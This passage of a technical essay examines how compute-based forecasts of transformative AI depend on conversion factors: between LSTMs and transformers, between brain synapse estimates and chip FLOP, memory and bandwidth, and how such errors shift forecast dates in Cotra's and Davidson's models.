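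The factor of 3.7 is an example of how savings can depend on scale even without a new architecture. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. DeepMind researchers later found that developers should increase parameters and training data about equally, an approach called Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to Chinchilla scaling saves almost no compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP but cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

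### Two exponents and no single conversion factor

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each type of model, using the form loss = 1.9 + A/Cᵅ, where C is training FLOP. For early-style transformers, A is 74.9 and α is 0.089. For LSTMs, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. The two types reach the same loss when

74.9 / (transformer FLOP)^0.089 = 39.7 / (LSTM FLOP)^0.067

Solving for the LSTM's FLOP and dividing by the transformer's gives

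LSTM FLOP / transformer FLOP ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × (transformer FLOP)^0.33

Because the exponents differ, the ratio isn't constant but rises about 4.5-fold whenever the transformer's compute increases a hundredfold.

| Transformer FLOP | LSTM FLOP for the same loss | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
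| 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁷ | 5,800 |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the last row extends the curves to about five million times that much compute. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the results. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, their 3,360-fold total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

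The LSTM curve may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both, but better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap or change the exponent. If LSTMs received less attention because they ran slowly on GPUs, the hardware lottery could have influenced this comparison even though the comparison counts only FLOP.

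The target of 22,000 is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that such historical estimates may be about ten times too high, because models with more compute also tend to use better algorithms. If so, the gains they reconstructed would be large enough to explain all the progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the opposite criticism, that the estimated share of gains that depends on scale is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but neither study supports a constant factor of two.

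### What this does to effective compute

Effective compute depends on which algorithm serves as the reference. Measured against LSTMs, a transformer run of 10²² FLOP counts as 1.3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, and a run of 10²³ as 2.7 × 10²⁶. Ten times as much computation therefore yields 21 times as much effective compute without any new algorithmic idea, whereas the increase is only tenfold when measured against transformers.

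Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the baseline architecture. They imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, with no other change. Algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but when they are compared with dense transformers, the only improvement is an initial twofold gain.

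Cotra and Davidson use the algorithms of 2020 as their reference, so transformers' advantage over LSTMs isn't part of their effective compute. But a forecaster who took a rate of progress from a period that includes the switch to transformers and applied it to a 2020 reference would expect software to keep improving as fast, even though that rate was partly due to larger training runs. If growth in compute then slowed, the forecast would be too optimistic about algorithms as well as hardware.

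A new architecture could also make a forecast too pessimistic. Suppose one matches today's transformers at 10²⁴ FLOP but improves on their scaling exponent by the same proportion as transformers improved on that of LSTMs. A result that would take a transformer 10³² FLOP would then take the new architecture only about 10³⁰. Tests at 10²⁴ FLOP would show no advantage, and in smaller tests the new architecture would look worse. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could miss such an algorithm until they had enough compute to test it at scale.

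### Where one factor still works

A single conversion factor is still useful over a limited range. Even between LSTMs and transformers, the factor only about doubles when compute increases tenfold. Someone who measured it at 10²² FLOP and used it at 10²³ would be wrong by a factor of 2.1, which is small by the standards of Cotra's forecast.

Different generations of transformer are much easier to compare. Gundlach and colleagues found exponents of 0.089 for early transformers and 0.093 for modern ones. With those values, the conversion factor changes less than twofold over a millionfold increase in compute. They also found little difference in exponent between two common optimizers.

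Running time behaves similarly. Dehghani and colleagues found that most measures of efficiency agree across versions of a single kind of model. In one experiment, they ran the same image transformer on Google's TPU v3 chips with the images cut into pieces of different sizes. Smaller pieces mean more tokens and therefore more arithmetic. The last column of the table gives running time per FLOP.

| Piece size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Billion FLOP per image | Milliseconds per image | Microseconds per billion FLOP |
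|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.5 | 7.17 | 91 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.6 | 1.30 | 74 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 0.39 | 88 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 118 |

The FLOP count varies 84-fold across versions, but the time per FLOP varies only 1.6-fold. Parameter count is a poor guide to speed here, since the version with the most parameters is the fastest.

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on whether developers keep using transformers. If a future design matched today's transformers at 10²⁴ FLOP and improved on their scaling exponent only as much as modern transformers improved on early ones, a requirement of 10³² FLOP would fall to about 4.5 × 10³¹, a difference small enough for a forecaster to ignore. An improvement as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers would cut the requirement a hundredfold, which a forecaster would have to take into account.

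## Whether brain estimates in FLOP/s can be translated to chips

Researchers can measure the conversion factor between two neural networks by training both and comparing their losses, but they can't do this with a brain because nobody knows its algorithm well enough to run it on a chip. A forecaster who bases a compute requirement on the brain therefore has to estimate the brain's FLOP/s from its anatomy, then decide what hardware that figure corresponds to.

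### From synapses to FLOP/s

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, that determines how much an arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. If the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires its own spike.

Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies three quantities:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

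He puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many earlier estimates assumed rates of around 100 per second, but by one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per spike at each synapse. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the voltage, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. His high estimate is 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds and leaves some room for learning. Multiplying the number of synapses by spikes per second and FLOP per spike gives a range from 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gets the same range for computing when each neuron fires,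 at 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 100 billion neurons. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

These figures count computation only when a spike arrives. A program that updates every synapse every millisecond does 1,000 updates per synapse per second whether or not a spike arrives, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain at one FLOP per update. Learning could also take more compute than Carlsmith allows. David Dalrymple, one of the experts he consulted, has since suggested about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, because each part of a neuron may contain around ten interacting variables that change 100 times a second. Dalrymple's figure would be much lower for a brain that didn't have to learn or form memories.

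The method can also greatly overestimate FLOP/s. Carlsmith tries it on NVIDIA's V100 chip, which has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's FLOP/s in the same way if the brain uses many synapses to do one simple thing.

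Carlsmith doubts that the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain has a single meaning, and he doesn't claim to have found it. He compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can calculate how many bricks would be enough to bridge the same river, but the steel doesn't correspond to any particular number of bricks. More recent papers have mostly adopted a figure as a convention. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its figure of 10¹⁵ from Carlsmith. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and describes it as a reference unit, not a claim that this much computing power would reproduce a mind.

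Cotra raises her estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to allow for less refined neural networks, but this allowance doesn't cover memory or links between chips. With α at 0.8, ten times the FLOP per subjective second requires 10¹·⁸, or about 63, times the training FLOP, because her formula also scales up the parameters and the training examples. By the same formula, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range become about seven in training FLOP.

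### Two estimates from communication

Carlsmith also describes estimates based on how much data the brain moves, though he has not vetted them. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him, assumes that each spike carries about ten bits and estimates that the brain sends about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances. A V100 exchanges more data than this with its memory and with other chips. If brains and chips that move similar amounts of data also do similar amounts of arithmetic, the brain needs at most the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

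The other estimate, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the benchmark that Heim mentions. In this benchmark, a computer starts at one point in a large random network and follows the links, or edges, to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. The search needs little arithmetic, but the next point could be stored anywhere in memory, so the score depends mostly on how fast the machine can fetch scattered data.

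AI Impacts treats neurons as points and synapses as links, and counts each spike through a synapse as following one link. That gives the brain about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The group found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS in eight leading supercomputers. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at least 100 times Christiano's figure.

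Part of the gap comes from what each method counts. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second and each spike carries ten bits, they send about 10¹¹ bytes per second, which matches Christiano's figure for nearby neurons. But AI Impacts counts each spike once for every synapse it reaches, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times.

The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS adds another factor of several hundred, but it reflects how much arithmetic supercomputers can do rather than how much the search uses. If each delivery took one addition, the brain's traffic would need only 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's main range. A conventional supercomputer able to carry that traffic would be capable of hundreds of times as many FLOP/s, but most of its arithmetic units would be idle.

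A brain and a chip also have resources in very different proportions. Carlsmith compares several of these resources, and the table shows how many V100s it would take to match the brain on each, assuming one byte per synapse.

| Resource to match | Brain | One V100 | V100s needed | Their combined peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.003 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
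| Short-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Memory (bytes) | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3,000–30,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷–3 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column spans almost seven orders of magnitude for the same brain and the same chip. The values also depend on the year of the chip. A V100 has about 100 FLOP/s for each byte per second of memory bandwidth, while Rubin has about 1,600 at its 4-bit training speed. Using Rubin instead of the V100 would raise the FLOP/s estimate for the same brain by a factor of 16.

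### Would one gaming card be enough?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that a single high-end gaming graphics card could probably run an AI able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers have had a few years to make the AI efficient. His claim does not cover training.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method but prefers 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He calls this a very conservative upper bound, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly instead of imitating neurons. He compares this to video game emulators. In the 1990s, a 25-megahertz computer could imitate a 3-megahertz games console well, but a near-perfect imitation of the console's circuits later needed 3 gigahertz. Byrnes would therefore divide his bound by about 100, though he doesn't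 justify that number. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to the bound before that reduction.

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the hardware needs of brain-like AI, broadly accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second but not the conclusion. The card reaches its peak only when it multiplies dense matrices, and the brain's connections are sparse. He estimates that at least 90% of the entries in a matrix of the cortex's connections would be zero. A program that stored those zeros and processed all 10¹⁵ entries 100 times a second would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

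Cannell's other objection is about bandwidth. A single brain has one stream of activity, so a program can't reuse a weight for many inputs at once. It therefore reads about one byte per FLOP, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so reading the weights would take 100 cards even if the arithmetic took no time.

Existing brain simulations support him on this point. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis that found that memory bandwidth and delays between chips were key bottlenecks in every type of neuron simulation it examined. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a new brain simulator, reports that an earlier simulation of the mouse cortex ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That is about 2% of the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives for the whole machine. But these simulations are designed to copy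 biology cell by cell, and Byrnes argues that an AI wouldn't have to do that.

He replies to Cannell that the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses hold much less than 10¹⁴ bytes of knowledge. He guesses that OpenAI's GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much knowledge as any person has of the things it covers, so a person's knowledge of those things would fit into one gigabyte. If that knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about ten gigabytes, a figure he later raised to 100. The brain may need many synapses for each piece of knowledge because a synapse both stores a weight and does the calculation with it. For example, the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small part of the visual field, while a convolutional network stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere.

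One reader objected that this assumes what Byrnes needs to show, namely that a 2022 language model already contains everything human language ability requires. Cannell thinks that shrinking the brain's network would save memory but add FLOP, because a compact representation usually takes more work to use. A program may have to go through all of it to answer one question, while a larger representation lets the program look up only the relevant part.

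Byrnes tests this with GPT-3, which is compact and uses all its parameters for every token. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, its language areas perform about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. He estimates that a comparable step in GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the compact system appears to need fewer FLOP, not more. Cannell estimates 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² for the language areas, and concludes that the two are about equal. Neither knows how comparable a 0.3-second thought is to a step in GPT-3, so the comparison can't reliably show a tenfold difference.

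### The same calculation on a 2026 chip

A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, reads 22 trillion bytes per second and performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. The table shows how many Rubin chips one brain-sized model would need under different assumptions. It is based on one byte for each synapse and one FLOP each time the program uses that synapse. The top row uses Byrnes's revised memory figure and his upper bound on arithmetic.

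| Way of running one model | Chips for arithmetic | Chips for storage | Chips for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes, all read 100 times a second | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, each read once a second, when a spike arrives | 0.025 | 350 | 4.5 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, all read 100 times a second | 2.5 | 350 | 450 |
| 10¹⁵ matrix entries, mostly zeros, all read 100 times a second | 25 | 3,500 | 4,500 |

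Cannell needed 100 RTX 4090 cards for memory bandwidth, and 4.5 Rubin chips would provide the same amount. But storing the 10¹⁴ bytes of weights would take about 350 Rubin chips, so capacity is a much tighter limit than bandwidth. Capacity was already the tighter limit on the RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing the weights would have taken about 4,200 of those cards, 42 times as many as reading them.

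Even 350 chips may be too few, because a program that skips the zeros has to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Distinguishing 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or about five bytes. That would raise the number of chips needed for storage to about 2,100, although most connections are probably short enough for a cleverer program to use fewer bits. Byrnes's version fits on one Rubin but would no longer fit on one RTX 4090, since his revised figure is four times the card's memory.

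Running many copies of the same model changes the result, because the copies can share one set of weights, as users do when their requests are batched. Rubin can perform about 182 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so the 4,500 chips in the bottom row of the table could run about 180 copies. Each copy would then need only 25 chips, the number its arithmetic requires. A FLOP/s figure therefore predicts the hardware for this program only if someone wants to run about 180 copies.

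Sharing weights saves less bandwidth when the program reads a synapse only after a spike. Suppose each step covers ten milliseconds and each neuron fires once a second. Then 1% of neurons fire in any step, and one copy reads 1% of the weights. If 180 copies are thinking about unrelated things, together they need about 84% of the weights in each step, and reading those takes about 380 chips. That is about two chips per copy, compared with 4.5 for a copy running alone, so sharing only halves the bandwidth each copy needs. The larger saving is in storage, because 180 copies use one set of weights instead of 180.

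Each copy still needs its own record of every neuron's voltage, much as each user of a language model needs a separate key-value cache. With two bytes for each of 100 billion neurons, reading and writing the record 100 times a second takes nearly two more chips per copy. If the copies learn from experience as people do, their weights soon differ, and each copy would again need its own 350 chips.

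In these calculations, the FLOP/s figure has almost no effect on the number of chips needed. Byrnes's version and Cannell's spike-by-spike version need the same amount of arithmetic, but the first fits on a single chip and the second takes hundreds. The number of chips depends mostly on whether an AI has to store something for every synapse in the brain, and then on how often the program reads what it has stored and whether copies of the AI can share it. Replacing the RTX 4090 with Rubin improves bandwidth only 22-fold, much less than the thousandfold difference between storing 100 gigabytes and storing 100 terabytes.

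### What this means for requirement estimates

If Cannell is right, using a brain estimate in FLOP/s to size a computer for one brain-like system would greatly underestimate the hardware needed. A system running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would use a fortieth of one Rubin chip's computing capacity, but its weights would fill the memory of 350 chips.

But Cotra's forecast depends on the cost of training, where memory is much less of a problem. Her central model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At ten bytes each, as in the LLaMA 3-70B example, training requires 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes of storage, or about 10,400 Rubin chips. A run of 10³² FLOP, the median for her short-horizon anchor, would take about two billion of those chips running for a year at 40% of their peak speed. Even if better algorithms cut the compute a thousandfold, the run would still need two million chips, far more than the 10,400 needed for storage.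 Training also reuses each weight for many examples, so Cannell's objection would matter mainly if the model had to learn from long sequences of actions.

Byrnes's argument would lower the training requirement. If a transformative model needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second instead of 10¹⁶, Cotra's formula would give a requirement about 4,000 times smaller. Byrnes doubts that such formulas apply to brain-like algorithms at all. Raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Cotra gives almost no probability to a requirement that low because developers had already trained systems with more. Byrnes can answer that they used the wrong algorithm, but then the arrival date of transformative AI depends on when someone finds the right one, which a FLOP estimate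 can't predict.

Forecasters can avoid converting synapses to FLOP by starting from existing AI systems, whose FLOP are already operations on chips and whose measured costs include the time spent waiting for memory. But they still have to judge how far those systems are from the target. Carlsmith starts from an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten images a second. In his middle case, he assumes that matching human vision on this task would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other plausible guesses give from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he puts little weight on the result. He suspects that the share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may be as hard to define as the fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

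Training compute can be compared in the same way. Cannell estimates that a person's language areas perform 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP over about 30 years, while GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. He attributes the difference to the brain having a larger, sparser network that learns from almost a thousand times less data. Developers have had plenty of text and little fast memory, so they have built smaller models and trained them on more data. An estimate based on those models doesn't depend on which estimate of the brain is right, but it assumes that the next systems will use memory and compute in similar proportions. A system that had to keep learning from scarce experience might need far more memory for each FLOP.

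## How errors in the unit change a forecast date

Under Cotra's formula, Carlsmith's range for the brain covers about seven orders of magnitude in training FLOP. That range spans fewer years if the effective compute available to developers grows faster.

### From a factor to a number of years

Suppose a developer can afford C effective FLOP today, and that amount grows by a factor of g each year. A requirement of R effective FLOP becomes affordable after t years, where

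t = log(R/C) / log(g)

If the true requirement is k times the estimate, log(R/C) rises by log(k), so the date moves by

shift in years = log(k) / log(g)

Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, puts g at 3.6 in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts and at 10.7 based on Epoch AI's figures for actual growth. Its review relies on John Crox's report card on Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), but the report card puts Davidson's original expectation at about 2.5. The table shows how far an error moves the forecast date at each rate.

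| Error in the requirement | 2.5-fold growth a year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |

The 3.6 looks like a slip. The review gives the same number for the actual growth of physical compute alone, and 3.6-fold growth doesn't fit Cotra's date. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast required growth of about twelve orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that takes 30 years from 2020, which matches her median of about 2050, while at 3.6-fold it takes less than 22. Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5.

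At that rate, Carlsmith's seven orders of magnitude correspond to almost 18 years. At 10.7-fold growth they correspond to about seven.

An error in the unit changes the forecast date only if it changes the ratio between the requirement and the supply. Crox estimates the requirement from existing systems. He puts the best AI of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, guesses that it could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and concludes that full automation needs 200,000 times as much. If the way he counted makes the 10²⁷ three times too high, the requirement and the supply are both three times too high and the date stays the same. Errors may not cancel in Cotra's brain-based forecast, because she estimates the brain's FLOP and the chips' FLOP by different methods.

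The formula also assumes constant growth, and Crox's results show how much this matters. He lowered Davidson's requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. With Davidson's original growth rates, this moved the date of full automation eight years earlier, from 2040 to 2032, which is close to the 9.3 years the formula gives for 2.5-fold annual growth. With Epoch AI's faster growth, which Crox puts at about 12-fold a year, the same change moved the date six years earlier, from late 2034 to late 2028, while the formula gives only 3.4 years.

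One likely reason is that Davidson's model caps the share of the world's computing that goes into training at 10%. Once developers reach the cap, growth slows and each factor of ten takes longer. Crox also expects money to limit growth after about 2030. A tenfold error would shift the forecast date by about a year if the date falls during the current boom, and by more if it falls later.

### Random errors

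Errors in a FLOP estimate multiply, so their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, their spreads add in quadrature, meaning that the square of the total equals the sum of the squares. Suppose the requirement has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, and the conversion factor between chips adds an independent error of 0.5, or a factor of about three. The total is

√(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04

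At 2.5-fold growth, the extra 0.04 widens the spread of dates by about five weeks. A forecaster this unsure of the requirement has little reason to worry about random errors in the unit.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to the review, accepts that independent errors partly cancel, but argues that this doesn't rescue Cotra's forecast because each number must be roughly right to begin with. Averaging several anchors reduces noise, but it can't correct a faulty method of choosing them. As evidence that the method is faulty, the essay cites the evolution anchor, in which nematodes (tiny worms) account for more than 90% of the computation. Astral Codex Ten had already argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. But all the anchors use the same unit, so if a FLOP on future chips does less than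 Cotra assumed, every anchor is too low and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

Errors in different conversions can also share a cause, which makes the total spread larger. If the conversions between chips, between architectures and between brains and chips each have an independent error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the total spread rises from 3 to 3.12 orders of magnitude. If a shortage of memory bandwidth pushes all three errors in the same direction, they add up to 1.5 before they combine with the rest, and the total rises to 3.35.

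The error in the unit may depend on the requirement. A system that has to learn from very long tasks needs the most FLOP in Cotra's formula, and each of those FLOP may also cost more. If the two errors always rise and fall together, their spreads of 3 and 0.5 add up to 3.5, compared with 3.04 if they are independent. This matters most for early dates. If developers can afford only one ten-thousandth of the median compute requirement, a normal distribution gives a 9.1% chance that this is enough at a spread of 3, 9.4% at 3.04 and 12.7% at 3.5.

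Uncertainty about growth matters much more. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra used single values for the trends in prices, algorithms and spending, so the final distribution left out her uncertainty about them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism, according to Astral Codex Ten. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 40 years at 2-fold a year, but 25 years at 3-fold. That 15-year difference is larger than the effect of a 100,000-fold error in the requirement at 2.5-fold growth. Cotra tested other values in a sensitivity analysis, but according to the review, she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

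### Errors that grow every year

A conversion factor that changes each year alters the growth rate. If a FLOP does 10% less useful work than a forecaster assumed, a one-time loss, the forecast date moves back about six weeks at 2.5-fold annual growth. If the useful work per FLOP falls by 10% every year, annual growth drops from 2.5-fold to 2.25-fold, and growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 34 years instead of 30. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the same yearly loss delays the date by only about half a year, because the loss has less time to build up.

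The choice of price trend similarly affects Cotra's forecast date. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* cites an estimate that prices took 3.5 years to halve in the preceding decade, compared with the 2.5 years she assumed, and predicts that progress will stay at the slower pace or slow further. Using 3.5 years instead of 2.5 lowers overall growth from 2.5-fold to 2.3-fold and delays Cotra's date by about three years.

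A reader of that critique replied that forecasters should care about the price of computation for large AI training runs, which may fall faster than the price of computation in general. The reader cited specialised chips, better networks and shorter number formats, but expected the advantage to last only about ten years. The reply makes sense, but adding these gains to a general price trend risks counting some of them twice.

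Suppose that over four years, chips come to supply four times as many FLOP per dollar. A factor of two comes from better chips and another factor of two from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5. If the shorter format does no harm to the model, training costs a tenth as much as before:

4 × 2.5 = 10

But training in 4-bit also requires new methods, such as ways to control rounding errors. A researcher who compares the running times of the old and new training methods on the same chip could reasonably count the switch to 4-bit as an algorithmic improvement and report a fivefold gain. A forecaster who multiplies this by the fourfold gain in FLOP per dollar gets a twentyfold gain.

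The extra factor of two over four years is a factor of 1.19 a year. If true growth is 2.5-fold a year, the forecaster expects almost 3-fold growth and puts the completion of the twelve orders of magnitude about five years too early. Both inputs are correct measurements, but they overlap, so the forecaster counts some of the growth twice. The extrapolation also assumes that developers can keep switching to number formats with fewer bits, which they can't do for much longer.

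The opposite mistake is to leave a gain out. A forecaster who tracks only chips' peak FLOP per dollar and the number of FLOP that algorithms need will miss the gains from programs such as FlashAttention, which raise utilization without reducing the FLOP count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers must work hard just to keep utilization steady as chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them. A company with steady utilization and ever larger runs appears to outsiders to have growing compute and no algorithmic progress. This omission doesn't affect the forecast while the trend continues, but if engineers ran out of such improvements, growth in useful compute would slow even if chips kept improving on schedule.

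Published growth rates are not always consistent. Crox points out that Epoch AI's figures of 2.6-fold annual growth in spending and 35% more computation per dollar each year multiply to only 3.5, short of its figure of 4.6-fold annual growth in training FLOP. The missing factor of 1.3 a year would compound to a factor of 15 over ten years. Crox says the 35% depends heavily on which years the estimate covers, and he considers values up to 60%. Longer training runs and differences in how each series treats number formats may explain some of the gap. A forecaster who fills the gap with a separate allowance for AI-specific chips could be double-counting a gain that the 4.6 already includes.

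### When there is no single threshold

Forecasters who use effective compute treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute, which they can measure in a small experiment and apply to a very large training run.

Crox warns that algorithms may act more like an exponent than a multiplier. Suppose a new algorithm turns C FLOP into the equivalent of C¹·⁰⁵ FLOP with the old one. It would multiply effective compute by 10 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 32 at 10³⁰ FLOP. A forecaster who tested it at 10²⁰ FLOP and assumed the same tenfold gain at larger scales would reduce a requirement of 10³² FLOP to 10³¹, but the true figure is 3 × 10³⁰. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the forecast date would be 1.3 years too late.

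That example still has a definite answer, but the forecaster needs a curve to find it. The curve is hard to measure in advance, because the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

If the requirement depends on the hardware, even a curve isn't enough to forecast the date. In the earlier example, one design for a system needs 10³⁰ FLOP and costs $1 trillion on standard chips, while another design for the same system needs 10³¹ FLOP but costs $100 billion on a specialised chip. Suppose a developer has $100 billion, the price of standard computation halves every 2.5 years, and nobody has built the specialised chip yet. The first design becomes affordable after 8.3 years, and the second as soon as the chip exists.

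If the chip arrives in year 5, the developer can train the system that year with 10³¹ FLOP. If the chip arrives in year 15, the developer can train it in year 8 with 10³⁰ FLOP. A forecaster who gives the early chip a 40% chance and the late one 60% can say that the system has a 40% chance of being affordable by year 5 and will certainly be affordable by year 9. This date forecast makes sense, but no single FLOP threshold would produce it, because the two dates have different FLOP requirements, with the higher one going with the earlier date.

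Someone making this kind of forecast would have to describe each plausible design separately, stating the number of FLOP and their precision, how much data the chips must store and move, and how many steps must happen in sequence. They would also need a price trend for suitable hardware and a probability that somebody builds it. The forecast date is the earliest year in which any design is affordable. Many of these inputs would be guesses, but the forecaster would at least have to state them.

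The forecast would also have to specify how much computation the finished model may use for each answer. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that test-time compute, which lets a model work longer on an answer, has changed how AI improves. By its account, GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about 100 times as much as the one before. If a model can make up for less training by working longer, the training requirement depends on what users will pay per answer. A commenter on the essay replies that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, which would limit how far it could replace training. According to Astral Codex Ten, the effect is probably too small to show up over twelve orders of magnitude.

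Davidson's general defence against such objections, as Crox quotes him, is that a sceptic can treat the framework as "some arbitrary one-dimensional scale" on which AI improves. A forecaster can use an arbitrary scale to put events in order, but can't date them without knowing how fast AI moves along it. Davidson gets that speed from trends in FLOP and algorithmic efficiency, so his dates still depend on the conversion factors.

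### Checking the forecasts against the record

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of a FLOP fairly well, although they underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year.

The price forecast was about right. Its halving time of 2.5 years means 32% more FLOP per dollar each year, close to Epoch AI's 35%. But both figures measure FLOP per dollar, and useful work per dollar may have grown at a different rate if the number formats changed.

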